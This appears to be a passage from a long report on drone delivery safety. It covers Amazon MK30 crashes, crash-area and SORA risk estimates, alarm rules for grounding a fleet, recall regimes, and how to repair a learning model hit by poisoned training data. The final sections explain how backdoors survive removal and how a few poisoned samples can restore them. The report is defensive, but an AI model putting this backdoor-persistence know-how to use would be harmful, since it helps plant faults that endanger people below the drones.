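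On 20 November 2026, an Amazon MK30 drone delivered a bottle of shampoo to a back garden in Huntington Woods, near Detroit. As it climbed away, it hit a fibre-optic cable and lost a propeller. It fell onto the garage next door and became wedged between the roof and an electrical cable, according to WXYZ's *Amazon delivery drone crashes into Huntington Woods garage*. A woman walking past filmed the fall, according to CNN. The FAA's preliminary report, quoted by Mint, lists the fibre cable, the garage and the power lines, but does not explain why the drone failed to avoid the cable. Aviation Week's *Amazon Crash Focuses Attention On Drone Delivery Expansion Plans* reports that both the FAA and the NTSB were investigating.

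We found no source that links any of these four accidents to data poisoning or names a faulty model version as the cause. The drone that started each accident hit a fixed object, and at least three of the four hit something that an accurate, current map could have shown.

### Checking the crash rate

Amazon's operation is now about as busy as the invented fleet. Mint reports that the company makes nearly 6,000 drone flights a day and had delivered hundreds of thousands of packages in 2026. Two of the accidents described above, in Richardson and Huntington Woods, happened that year. If "hundreds of thousands" means between 200,000 and 900,000, the rate was one accident per 100,000 to 450,000 deliveries.

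The example's rate of one in 100,000 is therefore reasonable, but the evidence for it is only two accidents, so the true rate could be about three times as high. There may also have been other accidents. The FAA requires operators to report accidents that cause serious injury or more than $500 of damage to property other than the drone, according to WXYZ's *Amazon delivery drone crashes into Huntington Woods neighborhood after hitting fiber-optic cable*. Unnamed sources also told the station about an earlier crash in Michigan, which Amazon denies.

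### Impact energy and crash area

The assumptions about the crash area and the chance of death are weaker. A moving drone's energy is

½mv²,

where m is its mass and v its speed, so doubling the speed quadruples the energy. The MK30 weighs about 83 pounds (38 kilograms), and FLYING gives its top speed as 73 miles per hour (33 metres per second). At that speed it carries about 20,000 joules.

EASA's *Guidelines for the Assessment of the Critical Area of an Unmanned Aircraft* (2024) uses 290 joules as the limit for a non-lethal blow to a limb. An MK30 at top speed has about 70 times that energy. Without air resistance, an MK30 dropped from rest would reach the limit after falling 80 centimetres, and a 1-kilogram drone would reach it after 30 metres.

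An energy limit alone is not enough to establish whether half of all hits are fatal, because the outcome also depends on which part of the body the drone strikes, how much its frame crumples and whether the rotors are still turning. A blow to the head could be fatal at a lower energy than a blow to an arm. A fatality rate of 50 per cent may be a fair estimate for a light drone, but it looks too low for one as heavy as the MK30.

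EASA calculates the crash area by treating a person as a cylinder 1.8 metres tall with a radius of 0.3 metres. A drone descending at 35 degrees travels 2.57 metres forward between head height and the ground. For a drone 1 metre wide, half its width plus the person's radius is 0.8 metres, so the area is

2 × 0.8 × 2.57 + ½π × 0.8² ≈ 5.1 m².

The example's area of 5 square metres therefore suits a small drone. A larger drone can slide along the ground and hit people beyond the point of impact. EASA counts the slide until the drone's energy falls to 290 joules. A drone with the MK30's weight and top speed would slide about 19 metres. If it were 2 metres wide, the area would be about 38 square metres after EASA's 40 per cent reduction for obstacles.

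EASA's standard areas are larger still, at 6.5 square metres for drones up to 1 metre wide and 65 square metres for those up to 3 metres wide. These areas already exclude the slowest part of the slide, so the table treats every hit within them as fatal. The crash rate, population and share of people outdoors are the same as before.

| Crash area | Hits that kill | Deaths a year | Deaths if all 167 drones crash |
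|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m² (original example) | 50% | 0.022 | 0.17 |
| 6.5 m² (EASA, up to 1 m wide) | 100% | 0.057 | 0.43 |
| 38 m² (83 pounds, 2 m wide) | 100% | 0.33 | 2.5 |
| 65 m² (EASA, up to 3 m wide) | 100% | 0.57 | 4.3 |

The original figures could therefore be 26 times too low for a fleet of large, fast drones. Even the last row is not a strict upper limit. In comments published by EASA, one critic objected that the method neglects drones that fly into the ground under control at a shallow angle or land normally in the wrong place. EASA accepted the comment in part. A learned model that mistakes a playground for an empty lawn could cause that kind of accident.

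### SORA 2.5

European authorities use a standard procedure for calculations like these, the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), which an international group of aviation authorities developed. It applies to operations too risky for the simplest drone rules but not risky enough to require full aircraft certification. The current version, 2.5, is in EASA's *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025). The target is fewer than one death on the ground per million flight hours. EASA chose it so that drones would endanger bystanders no more than crewed aircraft do.

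The operator begins with a ground-risk class, based on the drone's size, top speed and the densest area it could fly over or crash into. Over a city with 2,000 people per square kilometre, a drone up to 1 metre wide and no faster than 25 metres per second is in class 5. The MK30 exceeds that speed, so it would be in class 6 at least. If its route crossed a district with more than 5,000 people per square kilometre, it would move up to class 7.

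The operator can then lower the class by reducing the danger. Each point usually corresponds to a tenfold reduction in risk. Sheltering can lower the class by one or two points if most people below are inside buildings that the drone is unlikely to penetrate. A device that softens the impact, such as a parachute, can also lower it by one or two points. In the example, 80 per cent of people are sheltered, which reduces the risk only fivefold, so even a one-point reduction would overstate the benefit.

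The final ground-risk class and the risk of meeting crewed aircraft determine an assurance level from I to VI. An MK30-sized drone in class 6 that flies where such encounters are rare would need level V, for which EASA must certify the design. Subtracting one point for sheltering and one for a parachute would lower the drone to class 4 and level III, for which a national authority may accept the designer's own statement that the drone complies.

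An authority can sensibly accept less evidence about the rest of a drone if its parachute opens in time, but many deliveries end too close to the ground for that. In both Waco and Huntington Woods, a drone hit a cable as it climbed away from a garden. The authority should therefore ask how much of the flight the parachute protects before it accepts less evidence.

SORA's target is also a poor guide to common-cause failures. The invented fleet flies 730,000 hours a year, so the target would allow about 0.73 deaths. On the original figures, the fleet could lose every airborne drone four times a year and still meet the target, which no city would tolerate. EASA recommends examining common-mode (common-cause) failures when many drones fly relative to one another, as in a light show. It should recommend the same for any fleet whose drones share a learned model, even if they fly separately.

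SORA also excludes security, so an operator could complete the assessment without considering a poisoned model. It leaves damage to critical infrastructure to a separate assessment, which the operator should carry out with the infrastructure's owners.

### Routes and the number of drones aloft

The easiest way to protect people under a drone in cruising flight is to choose a route over less populated areas. Suppose a direct route covers 3 kilometres of suburbs with 2,000 people per square kilometre and 1 kilometre of a city centre with 10,000, while a 6-kilometre detour crosses areas with 1,000. If the chance of a crash is the same in every kilometre, the risk is proportional to 3 × 2,000 + 1 × 10,000 = 16,000 on the direct route and 6 × 1,000 = 6,000 on the detour. The detour is 50 per cent longer but reduces the risk by more than 60 per cent.

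SORA would base the direct route's risk on its densest part, even if the drone was there only briefly. Operators used to average the population along the route, according to Egis' *SORA 2.5 and the population density problem*. The aviation consultancy explains that an average is better suited to passengers, who are exposed for the whole flight, than to people on the ground. It has studied ways to account for the time a drone spends over each place. Operators need the average to predict total deaths and the figure for the densest part to see who bears most of the risk.

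Population maps based on census data show where people live, so a business district or park may appear empty at noon. EASA suggests map grid squares of 200 by 200 metres for flights up to 500 feet. A street market with 400 people in one square has a density of 10,000 people per square kilometre. Operators should route drones around a market this dense while it is open, since almost everyone there is unsheltered.

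Route choice reduces harm less in the last part of a delivery because the customer decides where that part takes place. Three of the four accidents happened in vertical flight or just after a delivery.

Limiting the number of drones in the air at once reduces the harm from a common-cause failure, but not from ordinary crashes if the operator makes the same flights later in the day. If 400 drones were in the air at dinner time and all of them crashed, the expected number of deaths would be 0.4 on the original figures, or about 10 if the crash area were 65 square metres and every hit were fatal. A limit of 200 would halve both numbers.

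The operator could also split the fleet between two model versions. A fault in one would then bring down only half the drones, but either version could be faulty, so the expected number of deaths would stay about the same. Avoiding the largest disasters is still worthwhile, because hospitals and fire crews can cope with two small emergencies more easily than one large one. Splitting the fleet offers little protection if both versions learned from the same poisoned recordings.

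### Cranes, cables and delivery sites

Tolleson shows how quickly an obstacle map can go out of date. If a drone operator scans a site every five hours, a new crane will stand for an average of two and a half hours before anyone records it. With 12 flights past the site in a 12-hour day, two or three drones would pass the unrecorded crane. Hourly scans would reduce the average to half an hour, or half a flight. It would be better still if crane operators or city permit offices reported cranes before they went up, but a drone operator could not count on every builder to report them.

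Flying higher also helps drones avoid cranes. The crane in Tolleson could reach about 300 feet, so a route at 350 feet would have cleared it even when fully extended. However, a drone that fell from that height without a parachute would hit the ground harder. Drones also still need onboard sensors to detect obstacles missing from the map. At 73 miles per hour, a drone covers 65 metres in two seconds, so it has to detect a crane from well beyond that distance.

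Thin cables are harder to map and to see. Michael Healander, whose company Airspace Link coordinates drone traffic, including Amazon's, told WXYZ that some places below 400 feet are not mapped well enough. He suggested putting more detection on the aircraft itself. The accidents in Waco and Huntington Woods, a year apart, support his suggestion. In each, the same model of drone hit a communications cable as it climbed away from a delivery.

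Amazon asks customers to keep about 10 feet (3 metres) of clear space, according to HNGN's *Amazon Delivery Drone Activates Safety Feature After Hitting Overhead Cable* (2025). This clearance helps keep people and furniture away from the parcel, but it does not address overhead cables and leaves little room for error in the drone's position.

FLYING reports that the MK30 releases parcels from about 13 feet, which is low enough for it to pass beneath some cables. Delivery site checks should therefore cover the air above the drone as well as the ground below. The drone could also climb along the same path it descended, unless wind has blown it or a cable sideways. Where a customer's garden has cables on several sides, the safest choice is to deliver to a nearby open space or send a van.

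WXYZ reports that the customer's home went on a no-drones list after the accident in Huntington Woods. Operators should use reports from customers and utility companies to add difficult addresses to such a list before an accident happens. A simple list of forbidden addresses is also useful because retraining cannot change it.

### Power, communications and emergency services

An operator can estimate the risk to overhead lines in much the same way as the risk to people. Suppose a city has 10 kilometres of lines per square kilometre, and a falling drone hits a line if it lands within a 2-metre-wide strip along it. Those strips cover 2 per cent of the city. With 22 crashes a year at random places, a drone would hit a line about once every two years. If all 167 airborne drones crashed together, three or four would hit lines.

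The accident record suggests that the everyday risk is higher, because deliveries bring drones close to the cables that serve houses. Most such accidents should affect few people. In Huntington Woods, the electricity company DTE briefly cut power to one home while crews removed the drone, according to CBS News' *Amazon delivery drone crashes into Huntington Woods home*. The crash also interrupted internet access for nearby residents, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Why did an Amazon drone crash in Huntington Woods, Michigan?* (2026), which cites NBC News. A drone that hit a substation or a main line could affect many more people. Only the utility knows which lines have no backup, so the operator should ask where they are and keep its routes away from them.

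Removing a drone from a power line takes longer than reaching it. Amazon's team arrived in Huntington Woods within ten minutes but recovered the drone only about three hours after the crash, with DTE's help. Neither residents nor the operator's staff should touch the aircraft until the utility has cut the power. Operators therefore need direct contact with each utility's control room, an agreement on who goes to the crash site, and a plan for several crashes at once.

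Buildings need protection mainly from impact and fire. The damage in Richardson and Huntington Woods was minor, but batteries burned in Tolleson, and a similar fire on a wooden roof or balcony could do much more damage. SORA requires many operators to have an emergency response plan for secondary effects such as fire. Fire crews should know in advance how to isolate the battery and how to stop the rotors, since a witness in Richardson saw the propellers still moving on the ground. They also need the drones' last known positions from the operator. If all 167 airborne drones crashed and one in ten caught fire, the city would have about 17 fires to find and put out at once.

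## Grounding and recalling a fleet

Most faults shared across a fleet are less obvious at first than seventeen simultaneous fires. The first sign may be a drone that stops sending its position or a customer calling to say a parcel landed in a pond. Gao and colleagues report that Skydio must then quickly determine whether the fault threatens other drones, and whether the customer should ground the fleet or keep flying. The cause might be an operating-system crash, which could affect every aircraft, or a hawk attack of the kind Skydio has seen, which affects only one. Skydio aims to respond within hours.

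The hypothetical fleet makes 500 flights an hour, so its operator should act before it knows why a drone crashed. It can stop new launches for an hour after any unexplained crash, which would cancel 500 flights. With one crash per 100,000 flights, these stops would cancel 0.5 per cent of deliveries, a small loss for the chance to catch a shared fault before more drones take off with it. The person supervising the flights should be able to order the stop without asking a manager.

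### An alarm rule for 500 flights an hour

A longer grounding costs far more, so the operator needs a rule for it, written before anyone is under pressure to keep flying. Suppose the operator grounds the fleet when two or more flights fail in the same hour. If p is the failure rate, the expected number of failures in an hour is m = 500p. For rare, independent failures, the chance of none is e^(−m) and the chance of exactly one is m × e^(−m), so the chance of two or more is

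1 − e^(−m) × (1 + m).

At one failure per 100,000 flights, m is 0.005 and the chance of an alarm in any given hour is about 1 in 80,000. The fleet flies 4,380 hours a year, so a healthy fleet would set off the alarm about once in 18 years. At one failure per 1,000 flights, m is 0.5 and the chance is about 9 per cent. An alarm is therefore strong evidence of a fault, but an hour without one is weak evidence that the fleet is healthy. A fleet with the higher failure rate would fly for 11 hours on average before the alarm, and five or six flights would fail in that time.

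Clock hours are a poor way to count, because crashes at 9:58 and 10:02 fall into different hours. If the operator instead counts any two failures less than 60 minutes apart, the average wait drops to about seven hours, and false alarms come about once in nine years. A separate daily count helps more:

| True failure rate | Two or more failures in a clock hour | Three or more failures in a day |
|---|---|---|
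| 1 in 100,000 | 1 hour in 80,000 | 1 day in 29,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 hour in 830 | 1 day in 43 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 hour in 11 | 94 days in 100 |

The daily rule detects the worst fleet on almost any day and gives a false alarm about once in 80 years. The hourly rule is still useful for a sudden collapse, when waiting until evening would be too long. Neither rule is good at detecting a failure rate of one in 10,000 flights. The daily rule would take 43 days on average to detect it, but the operator replaces the model after 42 days.

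To find such faults sooner, the operator can count events that are more common than crashes, such as abandoned descents and times when the monitor overrode the model. If the monitor normally intervenes on one flight in 100, the fleet has about 60 interventions a day. A rise to 120 would be far too large to be chance, and the operator would see it on the first day. Counting these events works only for errors the monitor can detect, so it would not reveal a model that mistakes duckweed for lawn.

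Operators are close to running fleets of this size. Amazon has proposed up to 1,000 flights a day from each delivery centre, according to AVweb's *Amazon Pauses Connecticut Drone Delivery Plan*. Six centres flying at that limit for 12 hours a day would together make 500 flights an hour.

### What the weather does to the rule

The calculation assumes that failures are independent, but they aren't in a storm, which affects many drones at once. Suppose it rains in one flying hour out of 100 and all the fleet's failures happen in the rain. The average failure rate is still one per 100,000 flights, but the rate in rainy hours is one per 1,000. The fleet has about 44 rainy hours a year, each with a 9 per cent chance of an alarm, so the alarm goes off about four times a year instead of once in 18 years.

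These alarms correctly signal danger, and they are false only if the operator takes them as proof that the latest model is defective. It makes far more sense to stop flying in rain after two failures, and then find out why the drones cannot cope with it, than to raise the threshold to allow for rain. Keeping false alarms nearly as rare as before would mean waiting for four failures in a wet hour.

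Staff who expect problems in a storm may also blame the weather for failures caused by a bad model. A staged release helps prevent this mistake, because staff can compare the old and new versions in the same weather.

### Preserving logs and finding the affected aircraft

Investigators need the evidence before anyone starts repairs. Skydio's drones upload their full logs only after landing, so a drone that crashes may carry the only copy of its logs. The recovery crew should secure the drone's storage before powering it up, because restarting it can overwrite old files. Staff also need to suspend automatic deletion in the cloud and keep the exact model file, its settings and the commands sent to the aircraft. Logs from drones that flew the same route safely are worth keeping too, because they may show the same wrong reading.

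The operator then has to find every aircraft with the same model version. The release plan shows which drones should have it, but a drone that was offline may have missed the update, so each aircraft should report the hash of its model file. But the model may not be the cause of the failures. Gao and colleagues describe how Skydio combines flight logs with records of where each part came from, customers' complaints and known issues in each software version. With similar records, an operator can also check whether the failed drones shared a batch of sensors.

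Suppose 200 of the 1,000 drones run version 31 of the model and the rest version 30. Two drones fail, both running version 31. If the version made no difference and all the drones flew equally often, the chance that both failures would be on version 31 is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 per cent. This is some evidence against version 31, and a third failure on it would reduce the chance to 0.8 per cent. It would still be wrong to blame the model without checking where the 200 drones flew, because they might all have been in the windiest district.

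When there is little evidence of what caused a failure, the operator should ground every drone that could plausibly share the fault, then return aircraft to service as engineers rule causes out. Grounding only the failed drones and adding more after each new crash would expose the public to crashes that a wider grounding could have prevented. If the suspected cause is a bad recording in the training data, the operator should also ground drones running any other software version trained on it.

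Some flights may deserve an exception to a grounding. At one crash per 1,000 flights and 0.001 expected deaths per crash, the expected number of deaths on the ground is one in a million per flight. Delivering shampoo does not justify that risk when a van could do it. Delivering blood urgently might, even with large, fast drones, for which the expected number of deaths is 26 times higher. If even one such delivery in 1,000 saved a life, the expected benefit would far exceed the expected harm. Hospitals and aviation authorities should agree on these exceptions before an emergency, and the exceptions should never cover a fault that could make every drone crash.

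### Bringing airborne drones down

On average, 167 of the invented fleet's drones are in the air when the order comes. Telling them all to land immediately would be dangerous, because each would have to find a spot among people, cars and cables, perhaps using the model suspected of being faulty. The MK30's "safe contingent landing" has this weakness because, FLYING reports, the drone switches to vertical flight and uses its onboard perception system to look for a clear place. That is sensible after a motor problem, but not when the perception system may be at fault.

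Surveyed bases are safer, as long as the drones do not all go to the same one. Suppose the operator has 20 bases and each can land a drone every 30 seconds. If the 167 drones are spread evenly, each base receives eight or nine, and the last lands within four and a half minutes of the first arrival. If all 167 went to one base, the queue would last 84 minutes. When the drones have enough battery to wait ten minutes, no base should receive more than about 20 at a time. With 400 drones airborne at dinner time, every base would receive 20, leaving no spare capacity if one closed.

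Dispatch software can assign the bases, giving priority to drones with the least battery power and holding the others at different heights. Drones should wait away from schools and busy streets, and should not release parcels on the way. If engineers suspect a fault in the function that detects other aircraft, even an orderly queue is risky, so the operator should spread the drones across more landing sites.

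An intruder who could forge the grounding order could stop deliveries across a city. The order therefore needs a digital signature, and the landing plan has to be safe even when the order is false. Drones that have lost their radio link won't receive the order and will follow the lost-link plan they already carry, so the operator must leave room for them at their bases.

### Blocking the version and reporting the fault

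Grounded drones can take off again with the faulty model if a technician restarts them or the update service reinstalls it. The operator should remove the version from that service and add its hash to a signed list of blocked models. Each aircraft checks its model against the list before starting its motors. A drone stored for three weeks will have an old list, so it should stay on the ground until it gets a new one. For drones that work without a network, permission to fly that expires after a few days has much the same effect.

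The operator also has to tell fire crews and utilities where any drones came down, and tell its suppliers, which may need to warn other customers about the same part. The FAA and NTSB need to know about accidents. For minor unexpected events, operators can file the FAA's UAS Flight Anomaly Report, which doesn't replace an accident report. The FAA uses these reports to help set performance standards and promises not to use them to punish operators. A bad model could cause hundreds of abandoned descents without a reportable accident, so these reports may be an authority's only early warning.

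### The crashes at Pendleton

A shared software fault brought down two drones in December 2024 at Amazon's test range in Pendleton, Oregon. Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), which republishes Bloomberg's investigation, gives the fullest account. Shortly before 10 a.m. on 16 December, an MK30 was landing after a test delivery when it cut power to all six propellers at 217 feet (66 metres). Four minutes later, a second MK30 did the same at 183 feet (56 metres) above the taxiway. One of the drones caught fire on the ground, according to an earlier Bloomberg report quoted by GeekWire.

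The lidar on each drone gave a false height, and the software registered the drone as landed. RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*, a third-party copy of the NTSB record, gives the probable cause as "An improper altitude indication from a recent software update", which led to the loss of power.

The rain's role is much less well established than the update's, because accounts of the weather conflict. Bloomberg, which reviewed NTSB documents, reported light rain and wrote that the update had made the sensors more easily confused by rain. FLYING, citing the NTSB's final report, wrote that there was no rain in the area that day. The copied record lists visual flying conditions, which can include light rain.

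The MK27, Amazon's previous model, had two metal prongs called squat switches, which the ground pushed in when the drone touched down. One of Bloomberg's sources said the MK27 accepted a landing only if two of its three sensors (the lidar and the two switches) agreed. Amazon removed the switches from the MK30 and has not explained why, but the older drone was designed to be able to land in customers' gardens, while the MK30 drops parcels from the air. Removing parts also saves weight and money.

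Three people familiar with the crashes told Bloomberg that the missing switches might have prevented them. Amazon called the report misleading. Its spokesperson Kate Kudrna said it was "irresponsible" to assume that replacing one system with another would have prevented a past accident (DroneDJ, *Amazon delivery drones crashed after mistaking rain for ground*, 2025).

The critics have the better argument about this fault. Two working switches would have shown that the drone was still in the air, and under the MK27's rule they would have outvoted the lidar. But switches can jam, and other independent sensors could provide the same check. Amazon appears to have accepted that lidar alone is not enough, since Kudrna said the company had found ways to replicate the removed sensors and now used several inputs so that one wrong lidar reading could not cause an accident.

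Amazon continued commercial deliveries for 32 days after the crashes, then paused them in Texas and Arizona on 17 January 2025 to change the drones' software. Whether it should have stopped sooner depends on which software the delivery drones carried, and the published accounts do not make this clear. The Pendleton drones were testing an upgrade. If the delivery fleet still had the older version, there was a case for letting it keep flying.

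Amazon said the crashes were not the "primary reason" for the pause. It later attributed the pause to dust in Arizona that could interfere with an altitude sensor, and said this problem had never caused a safety incident in service. By the time deliveries resumed, the company was calling the crashes unrelated to the pause, according to NBC Connecticut's *Amazon resumes drone deliveries after two-month pause*. This claim is hard to accept in full, because the crashes and the dust problem both involved false height readings, and the software changes covered height sensing.

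On 12 March the FAA approved what it called a demonstration test plan for the MK30, which validated "numerous software updates", including changes to height sensing. FLYING's *Amazon Drone Delivery is Back in Action* reports that Amazon evaluated the changes over more than 5,000 test flights and 908 hours. Testers put toy cars in landing areas, flew a helicopter at the drone and made its motors and main flight computer fail. They also tested it around construction cranes, but two MK30s hit a crane in Tolleson later that year. Deliveries resumed around the end of March.

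Five thousand flights without a failure would put the failure rate below about 1 in 1,700 with 95 per cent confidence. That limit may be too low, because another MK30 crashed in tests at Pendleton on 21 February, during the pause, and Amazon has not said whether that flight was one of the 5,000. Deliberately harsh tests are also a poor sample of ordinary deliveries. The count alone therefore could not justify Amazon's "complete confidence" in the drone. The change to height sensing is better evidence because it dealt with the known cause.

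The Pendleton crashes show that an ordinary update can make separate aircraft fail in the same way within minutes. Nobody has linked the crashes to data poisoning, and the accounts do not attribute them to a learned model. Amazon says the MK30 had made more than 6,300 flights before the FAA approved it for deliveries in October 2024, but those flights could not test software that came later.

The crashes also show a weakness in any emergency grounding. The first drone lost power after it began to land. If the same fault had appeared in a fleet over a city, an order to land would have put every drone into that same phase of flight. The drones would all have had to land eventually, so the operator's best option would have been to clear people from the bases and the approaches to them, then land the drones one at a time.

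### Pauses, directives and recalls

Amazon stopped deliveries in January 2025, and the published accounts mention no FAA order requiring it. A company can start a voluntary pause within minutes, apply it to any aircraft it operates, whatever rules the aircraft flies under, and decide when to end it. After the Tolleson crane collisions, Amazon stopped deliveries in Arizona on a Thursday and said they would resume on the Friday, although federal investigators had only just announced their inquiries (Shepardson, 2025, *NTSB, FAA to probe crashes of two Amazon delivery drones in Arizona*).

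An airworthiness directive is a legally binding rule that the FAA issues when it finds an unsafe condition in an aircraft, engine, propeller or appliance and expects the same condition in others of that design. Owners may not fly the affected aircraft unless they comply, for example by replacing a part or installing new software. Directives normally apply to designs with a type certificate, the FAA's traditional design approval. Many drones have none, because small drones under the FAA's existing Part 107 rules don't need one and some delivery drones fly under exemptions. To restrict these drones, the FAA would have to name them in the directive or use its power over the operator's permission to fly.

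In the United States, the Consumer Product Safety Commission oversees recalls of goods sold to the public and usually negotiates the remedy with the manufacturer. The commission's governing law excludes aircraft, which include drones under US aviation law, so this route suits a dangerous battery charger better than a faulty flight model. A manufacturer can still recall a hobby drone voluntarily, but a delivery company that doesn't sell its drones has no consumers to notify.

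The proposed Part 108 would put more responsibility on manufacturers. It would cover flights beyond visual line of sight at up to 400 feet (Roberson, Inman and Yepez, 2025, *Drone Beyond Line of Sight Proposed Rule*). Its ten-day deadline for reporting a hazard may suit a part that wears out slowly, but the hypothetical fleet makes 60,000 flights in that time. At one failure per 1,000 flights, 60 flights could fail before the report was due.

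Reporting a hazard doesn't correct it, so the final rule, still under review in early December, also needs to make clear who must stop the flights, who must pay for the correction, and whether the FAA has to accept a new model before the aircraft fly again. If the duty to correct falls only on the manufacturer, the rule might not cover a model that an operator has retrained.

| Measure | Who starts it | Which drones it reaches |
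|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pause | The operator | Any aircraft the operator flies |
| Airworthiness directive | The FAA | Designs named in the directive, normally those with a type certificate |
| Consumer-product recall | Usually the manufacturer, with the product-safety regulator | Mainly hobby products and accessories, with aircraft outside the US regulator's powers |
| Proposed Part 108 duties | The manufacturer, under FAA oversight | Drones of up to 1,320 pounds flying beyond visual line of sight under the new rule |

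For a learning fleet over a city, a voluntary pause is the only one of the four measures quick enough for the first hour. But the company loses money every day it waits, which makes it a poor judge of when flying is safe again. An authority should be able to keep the fleet on the ground until someone outside the company has examined the correction.

### Waymo's recall by software

Driverless cars already have a formal recall system that covers software. The driverless taxi company Waymo told the US road-safety regulator NHTSA on 10 December 2025 that it was recalling 3,067 vehicles to update their fifth-generation driving system. NHTSA had opened an inquiry 54 days earlier into cars that passed stopped school buses, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

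The recall has a public number, a count of affected vehicles and a named system. A drone fleet could use the same kind of record for a model version. Without one, an operator could withdraw version 31 overnight and release version 32 in the morning, and neither the public nor other users of the model would know about the defect.

On 12 January 2026, a month after the recall, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. The car sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered no, and the car drove past while the arms were still extended. Five other vehicles passed the bus, and there was no crash. The NTSB's findings are preliminary, and the agency has not stated whether this car had received the update.

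The car and the assistant together still did what the recall was meant to prevent. This does not prove that the new software failed, since the car stopped and requested help. A drone operator could make the same mistake by training a model to request help over doubtful ground, then giving supervisors a blurred picture and five seconds to answer. Before an authority closes a recall, it should test the original situation from start to finish, including the person who answers.

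A drone recall also has to account for battery life, which Waymo's did not, because a drone keeps using its battery until it lands. A car can often stop and wait for an answer when its software is uncertain, as this one did.

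## Repairing a poisoned or compromised model

Once the fleet is on the ground, the operator has to remove the cause of the fault, and the order of the work matters. If it replaces its signing keys while an intruder still controls a training server, the intruder can steal the new ones. If it retrains before finding the bad recordings, it will get another bad model. A sensible order is:

1. Secure the aircraft and the training servers.
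2. Replace every key that an intruder could have copied.
3. Find out when the first bad recording or label entered the training data.
4. Choose a model version from before that date.
5. Remove the bad data and retrain.
6. Test the new version and return the aircraft to service in stages.

An honest labelling mistake needs only the last four steps.

### Cleaning the aircraft and replacing the keys

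A drone under an attacker's control can report the correct hash for a model it isn't running. Technicians should therefore read the drone's storage with a separate computer, erase that storage, and reinstall the software over a cable from a copy kept offline. They also need to check for devices attached to the sensors and give the drone a new secret key, which may require a new chip. Recordings made after the drone was last known to be uncompromised should be kept out of training, even if their signatures are valid.

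How much work it takes to replace the operator's keys depends on which ones the intruder copied. If the intruder copied only the key that signs models, the operator can use the offline key to authorise a new one over the network. If the intruder copied the offline key too, an aircraft cannot distinguish the operator's replacement from the intruder's, so technicians have to install the new key by hand. At 15 minutes per aircraft, the hypothetical fleet of 1,000 would take 250 hours, or 12.5 hours with one technician at each of 20 bases.

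The training servers need rebuilding from clean copies. Staff should then check the training code, recordings and label files against hashes stored elsewhere, because an intruder can change a label without touching the image.

### Why reinstalling the software is not enough

Suppose ten recordings of the altered site first entered the training data for version 30 of the model, ten more were added for version 31, and the failures began with version 31. Reinstalling version 29 removes both bad models from the aircraft, but the 20 recordings remain in storage. The next training run will use them and may well produce the same fault. The fleet also keeps recording the site, since 12 flights pass it each day. The selection software should reject recordings of the site until someone has removed the object.

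Bad data is especially dangerous for a model that once had a backdoor. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) report in *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* that leading removal methods lowered the attack success rate, but a little further training on data with a few poisoned samples pushed it back above 80 per cent in most cases. Models that had never had the backdoor strongly resisted the same training. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) found that 50 poisoned samples could restore a backdoor after pruning, which removes suspect parts of a network. The backdoor returned much more slowly after the paper's own removal method.

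Deleting the original files may leave behind data made from them. Engineers often train on cropped or brightened versions of an image, and they may have built simulated scenes from the recordings. If the labelling model also learned from the altered site, it could put the same false label on new recordings.

### The records an operator needs

The operator can find all of this only if it kept data lineage from the start. The records need to cover:

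| Item | What to record |
|---|---|
| Recording | Flight, aircraft, place, time, hash, and why the software selected it |
| Label | The person or model version that made it, and every later change |
| Training run | Exact recordings and labels, code, settings, starting parameters, and the hash of the result |
| Model version | Aircraft that flew it and when, and any labelling models, monitors or later versions that depend on it |

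Engineers often start a training run from the previous version's parameters to save time, which is easy to forget when tracing a fault. Version 31 could then inherit a fault from version 30 even if its own training data contained no recordings of the altered site.

With these records, the operator can search for every recording made near the site, find that the earliest went into version 30, and trace everything that depends on it. The date of the first failure is a less reliable guide. Version 30 might have been trained on too little poisoned data to fail, like the language models that Souly and colleagues trained with only 100 poisoned documents in the data, but enough to cause failures after further training. It is therefore safer to restore version 29.

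An intruder on the training servers might try to rewrite the records, so the operator should keep them on a separate system that accepts new entries but doesn't let the training servers alter old ones. To protect privacy, the records can identify each garden by a code, and the operator can separately store the list that links codes to addresses.

### Rolling back when aircraft refuse old software

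Rollback is the fastest repair, because version 29 already exists and has its own test results. It takes almost no computing, but the fleet loses everything it learned from the 504 recordings selected for versions 30 and 31, most of which were not poisoned. If version 30 was the first to recognise snow, the operator has to stop flying in snow again.

Aircraft that refuse old versions, as a guard against attackers who resend them, will also refuse version 29. Instead of switching off that protection during a repair, the operator can release the old parameters under a new number. The signature has to cover both the number v and the hash of the model file:

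s = Sign(private key, (v, H(M))).

The operator signs version 29's parameters again as version 32. Each aircraft installs the model because 32 is higher than 31, and from then on it rejects version 31. The lineage should record that versions 29 and 32 contain the same parameters, or an investigator may mistake the old model for a new one.

The software that prepares camera images may have changed since version 29, so engineers need to test the old model with the current software. An intruder who stole the signing key may also have released a model with an enormous version number, which would make aircraft reject every genuine release. Version numbers should therefore restart under the replacement key.

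### Choosing a way to remove the poison

Rollback gets the fleet flying again, but the operator still needs a model that keeps what it learned from clean data over the past 12 weeks. Repair methods differ mainly in what the operator must already know.

| Method | What the operator must know | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|
| Rollback | A version from before the first bad data | Almost none |
| Full retraining | All the bad data | A complete training run |
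| Retraining by data shards (SISA) | All the bad data and which shards hold it | From 5% of a run to nearly all of it, with 20 shards |
| Approximate unlearning | Usually most of the bad data | Up to 10% of a run in the main test |
| Backdoor removal | A small set of clean data, and for some methods the trigger | Usually a short period of extra training |
| Federated recovery | Which drones sent bad updates | About 11% of the drones' original work in one test |

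Full retraining means starting from trusted parameters and training on everything except the bad data. If the operator has found all the bad data, the new model cannot have learned from it. Schoepf and Foster (2024) point out in *Potion* that any that remains can create the fault again. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* tested this by manipulating 1 per cent of a training set. Retraining failed to remove the damage even when the researchers had identified and deleted 80 per cent of the manipulated data. In the example, that would mean finding 16 of the 20 recordings and leaving four.

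The operator should therefore delete too much rather than too little. It keeps about 42 recordings a week, so discarding two suspect weeks would lose about 84. That loss is tolerable unless those weeks included something rare, such as the year's only snow. In that case, staff can check and relabel the valuable recordings by hand.

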